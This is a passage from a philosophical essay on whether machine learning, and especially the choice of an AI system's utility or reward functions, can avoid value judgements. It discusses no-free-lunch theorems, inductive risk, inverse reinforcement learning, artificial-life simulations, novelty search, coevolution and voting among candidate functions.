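This guarantee holds whatever the source is like. A method that picks the hypothesis with the *most* errors has no such guarantee, though the two methods do equally well on unseen cases if we average over all problems with equal weight. But the guarantee is relative to the model. If the model contains only 000 and 111 and the truth is 100, the method will pick a wrong hypothesis no matter how many examples it gets.

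The user therefore makes an assumption in choosing a model, and Dotan's fourth premise requires that assumption to be a value. In *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025), Sterkenburg discusses an example in which the assumption doesn't seem to be a value. A chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and infers that other samples of the salt have it too. The sample alone doesn't settle this, so the chemist also relies on Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This is an assumption about crystals, and the chemist can believe it without wanting it to be true. Andrews, in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), likewise argues that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources to start inference.

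Earlier observations presumably justify Haüy's principle, but inferring it from them requires further assumptions, which need justification too, and so on without end. Sterkenburg points out that non-epistemic values can't end this regress either, because if they could, they would solve the problem of induction. A chemist's hope that all samples of the salt have the same form, perhaps because uniform crystals sell better, is no reason to expect that they do.

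This seems to me the decisive problem with Dotan's argument.

The need for an assumption doesn't make every kind of assumption a good substitute for evidence. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson thinks that political values can legitimately guide research, but agrees that the gap between data and theory doesn't show which uses of those values are legitimate. She considers their guidance illegitimate when value judgments drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion.

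### Johnson's argument from underdetermination

Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* gives a broader argument that doesn't depend on equal weights. It starts from *underdetermination*, the fact that any finite set of data is compatible with more than one conclusion. Scientists and learning programs therefore need assumptions or preferences that narrow down the possibilities, which Johnson calls canons of inference. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five such canons: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the value-free ideal regard canons like these as purely epistemic.

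Johnson denies that we can separate epistemic canons from other canons, and develops two versions of an argument by the philosopher Helen Longino. The first concerns how people justify their canons. Kuhn's list favours theories consistent with accepted ones, while some feminist philosophers favour novel theories because accepted ones have often helped to hide women's oppression. Novelty and consistency conflict, and on this argument people choose between them partly for social and political reasons. If so, choosing consistency isn't value-free either.

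The second version concerns what a canon amounts to in a particular society. US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average sex differences in metabolism. Some twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson traces the mistake to a preference for simplicity and the assumption that male bodies are the standard case. In a society that already treats men as the norm, choosing the simplest theory can mean adopting that value too.

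The Ambien case shows that an apparently neutral preference can do harm, but it less clearly erases the distinction between the two kinds of value. The recommended dose was wrong for many women, so one can criticize the assumption behind it for inaccuracy alone. Social values may still help explain why researchers made that assumption and took so long to correct it.

### Inductive risk

Johnson's other argument, from *inductive risk*, extends the point of Nagel's medicine example to all hypotheses. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one always has to consider how bad a mistake would be.

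Johnson compares two uses of a program that recognizes human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy. If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as braking for no reason, and *p* is the probability that someone is in the road, then braking has the lower expected harm when 1 − *p* < 999*p*, or *p* > 0.001. In the office, if leaving someone in the dark is only as bad as lighting an empty room, the lights should come on when the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.5. The camera may provide the same evidence in both cases, but that evidence doesn't show how bad each mistake would be.

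The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that scientists could avoid value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which could also be wrong. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson leaves that question partly open but notes that most learning programs do more than report probabilities, because people use them to classify new cases.

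COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows how difficult it is to separate an estimate from the decision based on it. Its manual leaves the decision to its users, but studies suggest that such scores influence judges. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders could point to a different measure of fairness, by which a given score indicates the same risk for both groups.

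A program generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across two groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. It flags 40 people who will reoffend and 10 who won't in the first group, and 16 of each in the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but a flag is correct 80% of the time in the first and only 50% in the second. The designer couldn't determine which inequality is worse by collecting more data about the defendants.

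### Causes and reasons

Both sides of this debate sometimes call a choice "value-laden" without saying how values relate to it. The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes several ways they can. Values may cause a choice, and the choice may affect things people value. Values may also be reasons for a choice, either *motivating* reasons, for which someone actually makes it, or *justifying* reasons, which count in favour of it. In one of Ward's examples, a politician who owns nursing homes votes to expand healthcare for the elderly. The politician's motivating reason is profit, but the need to correct inequalities in healthcare could still justify the vote.

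Sterkenburg uses the distinction between values as causes and values as reasons to reply to Johnson. If machine learning counts as value-laden whenever values are among its causes, then it is trivially value-laden, because somebody had to think that a project was worth starting. The more interesting question is whether non-epistemic values supply the reasons for a design.

Sterkenburg thinks the inference from underdetermination is too quick for general learning rules. Johnson's argument against separating the two kinds of value depends on the social setting in which someone designs an algorithm. But theorists developed and defended rules such as empirical risk minimization to make predictions accurate in general, and an engineer in any setting can appeal to their work. The engineer can often appeal to knowledge of the subject for the more specific assumptions.

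Sterkenburg illustrates this with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it to apply a feature detector useful in one part of an image to other parts too, and to be less sensitive to small shifts of the digit. These choices reflect beliefs about images, and the team made them to improve the network's accuracy on new images.

However, Sterkenburg accepts that non-epistemic considerations inevitably enter when someone builds such a system. LeCun and colleagues wanted few mistakes, but their training method needs an error measure that changes smoothly as the weights change, and the number of mistakes doesn't, so they used the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Accuracy alone didn't determine this choice or how they set the initial weights. They also had to judge that digits from mail passing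 through Buffalo, New York, were representative enough.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations like ease of computation belong with the social and ethical values that interest Johnson. It would be a stretch to call the choice of a smooth error measure a moral position. Sterkenburg also doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which many philosophers consider the strongest argument against the value-free ideal. Ward thinks that argument makes most sense as the claim that scientists need non-epistemic values to justify choices in which a mistake could do harm.

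Johnson's conclusion is therefore more defensible than Dotan's argument for a similar one. Values enter machine learning through judgments about how bad different mistakes are and through many design details. The no-free-lunch theorems show only that a learner needs assumptions, and Haüy's principle is an assumption but not a value.

### When the functions are utility functions

So far, the hypotheses have been about something we can check them against. The chemist can examine another sample of the salt. If 100 and 101 are hypotheses about what some existing function does, we can apply that function to C and see which is correct. Functions can also be hypotheses about what a person already wants, which they can at least match or fail to match. But when a designer is choosing between 100 and 101 as a new machine's utility function, neither describes preferences the machine already has.

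In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton describes the traditional contrast between facts and values. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, but they can hold conflicting values without either being wrong. Norton therefore thinks it is misleading to call criteria like simplicity "values", since this suggests that scientists choose them freely. Philosophers disagree about whether the contrast holds for moral values.

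A *moral realist* thinks there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, we can treat 100 and 101 as rival claims about whether C is good, and at most one of them is right. A retention rule can then be better or worse at keeping correct functions, as a thermometer can be at measuring temperature. The realist can deny that all criteria are equal. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out, for the same reasons they don't make all scientific hypotheses equal.

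But the realist needs evidence about what is good, and an assumption that connects this evidence with the moral facts. People's moral intuitions might be evidence if they are reliable enough. If exactly one of the eight functions is correct, a uniform random draw has a one in eight chance of picking it, but nobody can recognize it without judging A, B and C or trusting some other sign of correctness. To adopt a retention rule because it keeps functions that approve good outcomes, the realist also has to judge that those outcomes are good, which is a value judgement even if realism makes it true or false.

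Inductive risk is also harder to handle here than in the case of the car. The car's designer could decide how bad a collision is without knowing whether anyone was in the road. With utility functions, how bad a mistake is depends on which function is correct. Suppose the machine has the function 100 and must choose between B and C. It has no preference, so it may bring about B, which is a loss if 101 is correct but not if 100 is. To weigh such losses, the designer would also need to know whether one unit of value according to 100 is worth as much as one unit according to 101, which the functions don't specify.

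An *anti-realist* denies that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. If that is right, and the designer isn't trying to match anyone's attitudes, C has no true value, so accuracy can't favour 100 or 101. Something like Dotan's conclusion then follows for utility functions without any theorem. Rushing's objection doesn't help, because no better description of the problem would make one function more accurate than another.

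The anti-realist still needs epistemic values to check whether a function passes a test or to predict what a machine with that function would do. Consistency can rule out some sets of preferences, but functions 100 and 101 are both consistent. Any justification for preferring one of them must appeal to something someone cares about, even if only the fairness of a lottery. The engineer who keeps 101 may be motivated only by a salary, which would explain the choice but wouldn't justify having the machine bring about C.

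## Selecting the reward functions that fit human behaviour

A designer might be able to select reward functions without making a value judgement, by generating them at random and keeping the ones that explain what people do. A reward function can match or fail to match what a person already wants, so the designer would have to observe people carefully but would not need an opinion about whether what they want is good.

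### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain someone's actions. A typical program guesses a reward function, computes how a person pursuing it would behave, and adjusts the guess until this matches the recorded behaviour. Since people don't always choose the best option, many programs assume only that they choose better options more often. In the usual version, called *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. If a commuter has two routes to work and Q is 1 higher for one of them, the commuter takes that route about 73% of the time.

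The method can handle very large problems. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers, without having to specify how travellers weigh traffic against hills or scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

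### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly how people turn rewards into actions can't fully recover the rewards. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 80% of days and walks on the rest. Under Boltzmann rationality, a reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the bus and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for walking reproduces these figures exactly. Log probabilities work as rewards in the same way for any behaviour in which every available action has a nonzero probability. But as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a reward that rationalizes someone's behaviour need not be the one they actually have.

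More generally, we can pick any number *h*(*s*) for each situation *s* and replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* there with

*r*(*s*, *a*) + β · E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

Here *s*′ is the next situation, E[*h*(*s*′)] is the expected value of *h* there, and β is the factor by which the person discounts rewards one step later. The person gets a bonus for arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving, so the best course of action stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of this kind.

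The differences between reward functions matter when circumstances change. For example, two functions can predict the same routes for a traveller today but different routes once a bridge closes. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can help tell the functions apart, and so can an assumption about one of the rewards. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of serial fiction readers that assumes giving up on a story has a reward of zero and measures the other rewards relative to that. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even if they fit the behaviour perfectly.

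Some recent work tries to recover less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) tries only to preserve how players would respond to each other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If we know only that their average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, we can work out their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. For example, someone who has learned to always choose A might like B much more than C, or the reverse.

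### Planners and rewards

All these results assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

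Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is trivial, because *p* can be the planner that produces π for every reward function.

To see what this means, suppose someone always smokes when offered a cigarette. The table shows four explanations.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for refusing | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
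| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | smokes |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | smokes |
| Smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | smokes |
| Adds 2 to the reward for smoking because of a craving, then takes the higher | 0 | 1 | smokes |

A helpful machine would offer cigarettes if the first explanation is correct and withhold them if the second or fourth is. If the third is correct, it would have no reason to do either.

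We can construct the first three explanations for any policy. Let *g* be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and let −*g* be the planner that takes the action with the lowest. Let *S* be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and let *i* be the planner that ignores rewards and follows the person's policy. Then (*g*, *S*), (−*g*, −*S*) and (*i*, 0) all produce the observed behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. The person is fully rational in the first, fully anti-rational in the second, and wants nothing in the third.

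The proposed criterion has a serious problem, because which reward functions fit a person's behaviour depends on how we assume that person chooses actions. Suppose a generator assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to smoking and to refusing, which makes four candidate functions. If we assume that a person who always smokes takes the action with the higher reward, only the function that rewards smoking alone explains their behaviour. If we assume that they take the action with the lower reward, only the function that rewards refusing alone does. If we allow any planner, meaning any rule for choosing actions given the rewards, all four functions fit and the criterion rules none of them out.

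### Why simplicity doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong show that a preference for functions with short programs doesn't identify the right planner and reward, even though the same preference can get around the no-free-lunch theorems in prediction.

They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the person's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy, and so every compatible pair contains a program for the person's behaviour. Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines of code in addition to the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations available. If the shortest program for the smoker's whole behaviour took a billion bits, every compatible pair would need roughly a billion or more, and the degenerate pairs might exceed the minimum by a few hundred.

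Suppose (*p*, *R*) is the explanation we want to find. Then (−*p*, −*R*) also fits the behaviour, with the person wanting the exact opposite and always acting against it. Reversing both parts takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a reward or finding the highest one, take little code. A contrived language could make the right pair the simplest, but its designer would already have to know which pair was right.

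Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Much of this information isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and an argument sometimes changes people's minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. Even if it is false, the reasonable reward function and its opposite are still nearly tied on simplicity.

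An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers whether other measures of simplicity would do better. One suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out all three degenerate pairs. But a planner could still ignore rewards in some situations and be greedy in the rest, which would allow any division of complexity between planner and reward.

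The choice among compatible pairs matters when a machine is going to act on the reward function, but not when someone only wants to predict what the smoker will do, since all the pairs give the same predictions.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

The *regret* of a policy is the best total reward obtainable minus the total the policy obtains. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

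In the smoking example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. This happens when the machine brings about an action worth −1 and the other action was worth 1. A machine that always offers the cigarette, or always withholds it, risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin gets 0 on average in the same case, so its average regret is 1.

The theorem assumes that every reward function within the range is still possible. It concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a large loss is likely. A designer with good reason to think that people rarely want the opposite of what they pursue can expect to do much better than the worst case, but the behaviour alone doesn't provide that reason.

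### Assumptions that people share

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't deduce from observations. They compare this with David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

An obvious reply is that people constantly work out what others want, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and infer that people must already share normative assumptions, so programmers can often rely on their own. For example, a company might want to remove clickbait from its website. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't want to see on reflection, so programmers can't identify it from a record of clicks. But they can label examples in a way that most users would agree with.

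That may be enough for many practical purposes, but the criterion still isn't neutral, because the programmers' assumptions determine the result wherever people disagree.

### Learning how people make mistakes

Another reply is that a program could learn how people err instead of relying on a programmer's assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. The program modelled the agents' planning with a neural network, and adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together until they matched the agents' moves.

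In one version, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent. The rewards that this version inferred were good enough to obtain 86% of the maximum possible reward on average, compared with about 3% for the version without this training. But the version without it was better at predicting the agents' moves in new grids. For a perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the other version. It had found an explanation that predicted well but was nearly useless as an account of what the agents wanted, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

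Shah and colleagues also trained the planner on tasks whose rewards they already knew, which obtained 90%. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea by skipping the planner and training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. The network can learn from demonstrations that are far from optimal, provided the behaviour comes from the same source in training and in use.

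Researchers know a simulated agent's rewards because they chose them. With people, they could set a task and assume that participants are trying to do it, but they would also have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the task as they do when choosing a career or a spouse. This assumption is more modest than a complete theory of human irrationality, and researchers can test parts of it, but only when someone already knows what the person wants.

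Small errors in such assumptions may matter a lot. Schwarzer and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no model of how preferences relate to behaviour will ever be entirely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they study which errors a method can tolerate.

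### Asking people, or looking inside

We could also ask the smoker. If they say they want to quit, this seems to favour the explanation that involves a craving, but we need to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Answering a question is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would say the opposite of what served their wishes. The assumption is much more plausible than most theories of bias, and it rules out many strange explanations.

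Selecting reward functions that fit human behaviour doesn't settle what to do when words and actions conflict. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found such a conflict in language models. They gave the models 24 personas and compared their choices in standard preference tests and in three games where private gain conflicts with the interests of others. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, though a model fitted to one game had some success in predicting the others. People may differ from language models, but anyone who finds a similar mismatch in people has to decide which source to trust.

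Evidence about a person's mental processes might help more. The 2017 appendix describes Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If she calls because her cards lead her to expect a win, she wants the money. If she infers from Bob's confidence that she will lose, and calls for that reason, she wants him to win. Her reasoning therefore distinguishes two explanations that fit the same action. However, an observer would need to know which parts of her brain represent winning and losing, and identifying them also requires assumptions.

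### Learning a value system

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn how much weight people give to different values. They use two driving routes as an example. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slower but uses less fuel, and scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so takes the motorway.

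The method infers the weights from choices like this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has already listed the relevant values, that people agree on what each value means, that experts can compare options by each value, and that drivers choose rationally according to a weighted sum of these values.

The inference depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose a driver cares only about time and takes the motorway because they wrongly believe that the city route is slower. A program that assumes accurate beliefs would infer from this choice that efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, even though the driver gives sustainability no weight. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that if a model leaves out people's beliefs or constraints, the effects of those factors can be mistaken for preferences.

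### Is an assumption about mistakes a value judgement?

Some assumptions about how people err are ordinary factual claims. Shah and colleagues mention a student who expects to write a paper in two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. We can test whether students generally underestimate how long papers take by comparing their forecasts with how long the papers actually take, without assuming that finishing papers is good.

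One can even claim that a choice frustrates someone's goals without approving of those goals. A swindler may know which mistakes lead customers to buy things they don't want, and be pleased that customers make them. In Nagel's terms, the swindler is making a characterizing judgement rather than an appraising one. The name "normative assumption" is therefore slightly misleading, because some of these assumptions are normative only in that they concern how well people meet a standard of rationality.

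But the standard may be in dispute. If the smoker wants to quit in the morning and wants a cigarette in the evening, someone has to decide whether the evening choice is a mistake or a change of mind. That decision can be correct or incorrect if there is a psychological fact about which wish is really the smoker's, as there is about Alice's reasons. If there is no such fact, it is less clear what would make the decision correct. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from their society, and preferences as something they construct from memory, identity and social context. On that view, a designer who calls the evening choice irrational is applying a social norm. If designers adopt that norm because they think people ought to live by their long-term plans, they are making an appraising judgement.

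Even after settling all these questions correctly, a designer would have to decide whose behaviour the reward functions should fit and whether a machine should pursue what those people want. Dale and Saad's worry about humanity's moral record applies here, because a reward function that accurately describes a cruel person will reward cruelty.

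## Selection without a criterion chosen in advance

A designer who fits reward functions to human behaviour still has to decide whose behaviour to fit. The designer might avoid that decision by writing no criterion and letting the process supply its own. Researchers have built artificial worlds in which programs survive or die without anyone scoring them, and we can also imagine schemes in which the candidates score each other, or themselves.

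### Survival in an artificial world

The best-known world of this kind is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its individuals are short programs that copy themselves and share a memory of 60,000 instructions. A program becomes common if it makes copies faster than the system deletes them, whereas most evolutionary simulations copy and select individuals by criteria that someone wrote beforehand.

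Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Mutation soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead. Later programs took the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. Programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs appeared after that, followed by cheats of 27 instructions that exploited them. Ray had planned none of these strategies, and he concluded that the creatures invent their own fitness functions.

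But Ray did write the rules that affect which programs survive and reproduce. Programs take turns using the processor, and each gets time proportional to its length raised to some power. A power below 1 favours short programs, and under such rules small parasites multiplied. A power above 1 favours long programs, which in one run grew past 23,000 instructions. At a power of exactly 1, which Ray calls size-neutral, lengths stayed near 80 for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. Ray also set the mutation rates and wrote a "reaper" that deletes programs when memory fills up, generally starting with old ones and those that have made many errors.

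These choices need not express any opinion about the survivors. Ray judged that diverse artificial life was worth studying, but he didn't have to think parasites were good. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen says reproductive success only appears to be a neutral substitute for human judgements about which species are better. It is neutral as a description of what happens in Tierra. But someone who installs a survivor in a machine *because* it survived is treating survival as a qualification, which is an appraising judgement.

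The rules of a world can also act as a criterion that nobody wrote down. Suppose machines with our eight functions live in a simulation where bringing about A recharges their batteries. Machines with the function 100 recharge whenever they can, while machines with 011 avoid bringing about A and run down. The survivors will mostly approve A, though nobody wrote "approve A" in the code. Whoever made A recharge the batteries may not have noticed that this had the same effect as writing that rule.

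In Avida, which grew out of work with Tierra, the designer's standard is explicit. Ofria, Bryson and Wilke write in *Avida* that Chris Adami wanted programs to evolve the ability to add two numbers, so he gave extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two of its inputs. A program could use this time to copy itself. *Computational Life* (2024) describes such bonuses as adding a concept of fitness, and notes that Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written ancestor.

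In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used no ancestor and instead filled a grid with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The system joins two programs end to end, runs the result and splits it into two programs again. The system itself never copies a program, but a program that happens to overwrite its partner with itself will spread. Programs that solve a set arithmetic problem are always eligible to be paired, while the others have a 30% chance of being eligible.

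Self-copying programs appeared and took over. The first successful kind used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell as it spread, despite the reward for solving them. A more compact kind later replaced it. The same replacement happened more slowly when Cicala and colleagues removed the reward. The criterion that designers write therefore doesn't always have the most effect, and selection can consistently favour one kind of program even without a written criterion.

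Ray quotes Peter Cariani's warning that devices with evolved criteria would be of little use to us because their criteria might diverge from ours. This divergence is what attracts someone who wants values that nobody picked. But designers often find it hard to avoid interfering with the results. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, some of which exploited a bug in the simulated physics and moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles observes that Sims's intentions were implicit in the fitness criteria and became explicit when he stepped in to encourage "interesting" creatures and prohibit "inelegant" ones.

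### Novelty and minimal criteria

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed searching without an objective by rewarding candidates only for being different. Objectives can mislead a search, which is one reason to try this. Cicala and colleagues found that isolated populations with a single hard problem to solve made no progress, even when rewarded for partial improvements. Populations that occasionally exchanged programs with others working on easier problems did solve hard ones.

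In Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search*, the score of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar candidates:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), summed over the *k* nearest neighbours μᵢ.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. A program needs a description of each candidate's behaviour to calculate distances. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with robots in a maze, the description was the robot's final position, so two robots that reached the same spot by different routes counted as identical.

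The choice of description can reverse the result. Suppose the archive contains 100 and 010, *k* is 2, and we are asking whether 001 or 110 is more novel. We could measure distance by counting the digits that differ, or by comparing how many outcomes each function approves.

| Candidate | Novelty by differing digits | Novelty by number of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |

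The search selects 001 with the first measure and 110 with the second. A designer might choose the second measure because it is quicker to compute, which isn't a value judgement about the outcomes. But a designer who chooses it because they think it doesn't matter which outcomes a machine approves is making such a judgement.

A common objection is that novelty search still has an objective, which is diversity. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reply that some related algorithms don't select for diversity the way others select for fitness. These algorithms sort candidates into niches and let them compete only within their niche, so an unusual candidate survives because it has few rivals. This may be right about the mechanism, but someone still has to define the boundaries between niches, which again requires a description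 of behaviour.

Hamidi and Deacon also discuss *minimal criteria*, another idea from Lehman and Stanley. A candidate only has to pass a threshold, as an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this one requirement was enough for evolution to produce flight, vision and hearing, even though none of them was a goal. For our functions, a minimal criterion might be "rate at least one outcome above another", which removes 000 and 111 and doesn't rank the other six. This constrains the choice much less than "approve A" does, but it is still a criterion, and a designer who thinks machines ought to have preferences would be making a value judgement by adopting it.

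A search guided by novelty scores can produce trivial variations forever, so some recent systems use a language model to pick what is worth trying. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses one to pick tasks that would be interesting for an agent to learn next, given what the agent can already do. The designers don't have to define "interesting", because the model has learned a sense of it from human writing. This replaces one person's criterion with an average of many people's. The model's answer may be only a report of what people tend to find interesting, but a search that follows it uses their appraisals as its criterion.

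### Coevolution

In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on the other candidates. Sims also ran contests in which two creatures competed for a block. Ray (1997) points out that the rival's body was evolving too, so Sims had not specified a large part of the fitness function. Sims had still decided that the creature holding the block won.

Coevolution might seem to help the proposal in another way, because the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't always apply to it. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, study programs that train by playing each other until the designer picks a champion, which then faces an unknown opponent. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff to strategy *x* against response *y*, they score the champion by its worst case,

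*g*(*x*) = min *f*(*x*, *y*), taken over all responses *y*.

The original theorem requires a performance measure that depends only on the values the search has sampled. The worst case can depend on a game that nobody played in training, so it does not meet that condition.

They give a small example with two strategies, two possible responses and two possible payoffs, high and low. Each of the four pairings of strategy and response can have either payoff, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. A strategy is safe if its payoff is high against both responses. Suppose the designer can play at most two training games before picking a champion.

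- Picking without any training finds a safe strategy for 4 of the 16 functions.
- Trying both strategies against the same response, and picking one with a high payoff if there is one, finds a safe strategy for 6.
- Trying one strategy against both responses, and switching to the other if it isn't safe, finds a safe strategy for 7. These are all the functions that have one.

All 16 functions count equally here, but one way of searching is better than another. Wolpert and Macready prove that this advantage also exists in larger games. When there are many strategies and payoffs vary continuously, testing one strategy thoroughly gives an expected worst-case payoff about 37% higher than not testing, while testing every strategy once gives almost no improvement.

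Wolpert and Macready argue in "Coevolutionary Free Lunches" that the no-free-lunch result still holds in biology, because evolution doesn't train a champion for a later contest. This supports Häggström's guess that one could devise a similar theorem for species that evolve together.

The free lunch makes some methods better at finding a champion with a good worst case, once someone has decided what counts as a payoff and chosen to judge champions by their worst case. It doesn't supply a criterion for choosing values. Suppose one strategy has payoffs of 10, 10, 10 and 0 against four opponents, and another always gets 5. The second has the better worst case, 5 compared with 0, but the first has the better average, 7.5 compared with 5. Preferring one measure to the other usually involves a judgement about how bad a rare loss would be.

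### Letting the candidates vote

Another idea is to decide what to approve by a vote among the candidates, treating each of the eight functions as a voter and each 1 as a vote for the corresponding outcome. A gets four votes, from 100, 101, 110 and 111. B and C also get four each, so the election is a tie.

It doesn't help to score the candidates instead of the outcomes, by counting how often each one agrees with the eight voters. On each of A, B and C, four voters agree with any given verdict, so every candidate scores 12.

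The outcomes tie because of symmetry. If a set of voters is closed under permutation of the outcomes, shuffling A, B and C leaves the set unchanged, so every outcome gets the same number of votes. The generator that first draws the number of approved outcomes also produces a tie if we weight the votes by probability.

We need an uneven electorate to get a result. If 011 loses its vote, A wins by four votes to three, but someone who removes 011 in order to favour A has simply chosen A. Chance could also make the electorate uneven, for instance if we generate nine voters by tossing a coin for each outcome. Each outcome then gets a majority verdict, which is equally likely to be approval or rejection, and the three verdicts are independent. Together they match each of the eight functions with a probability of 1/8, so the election is equivalent to drawing one of the functions by lot.

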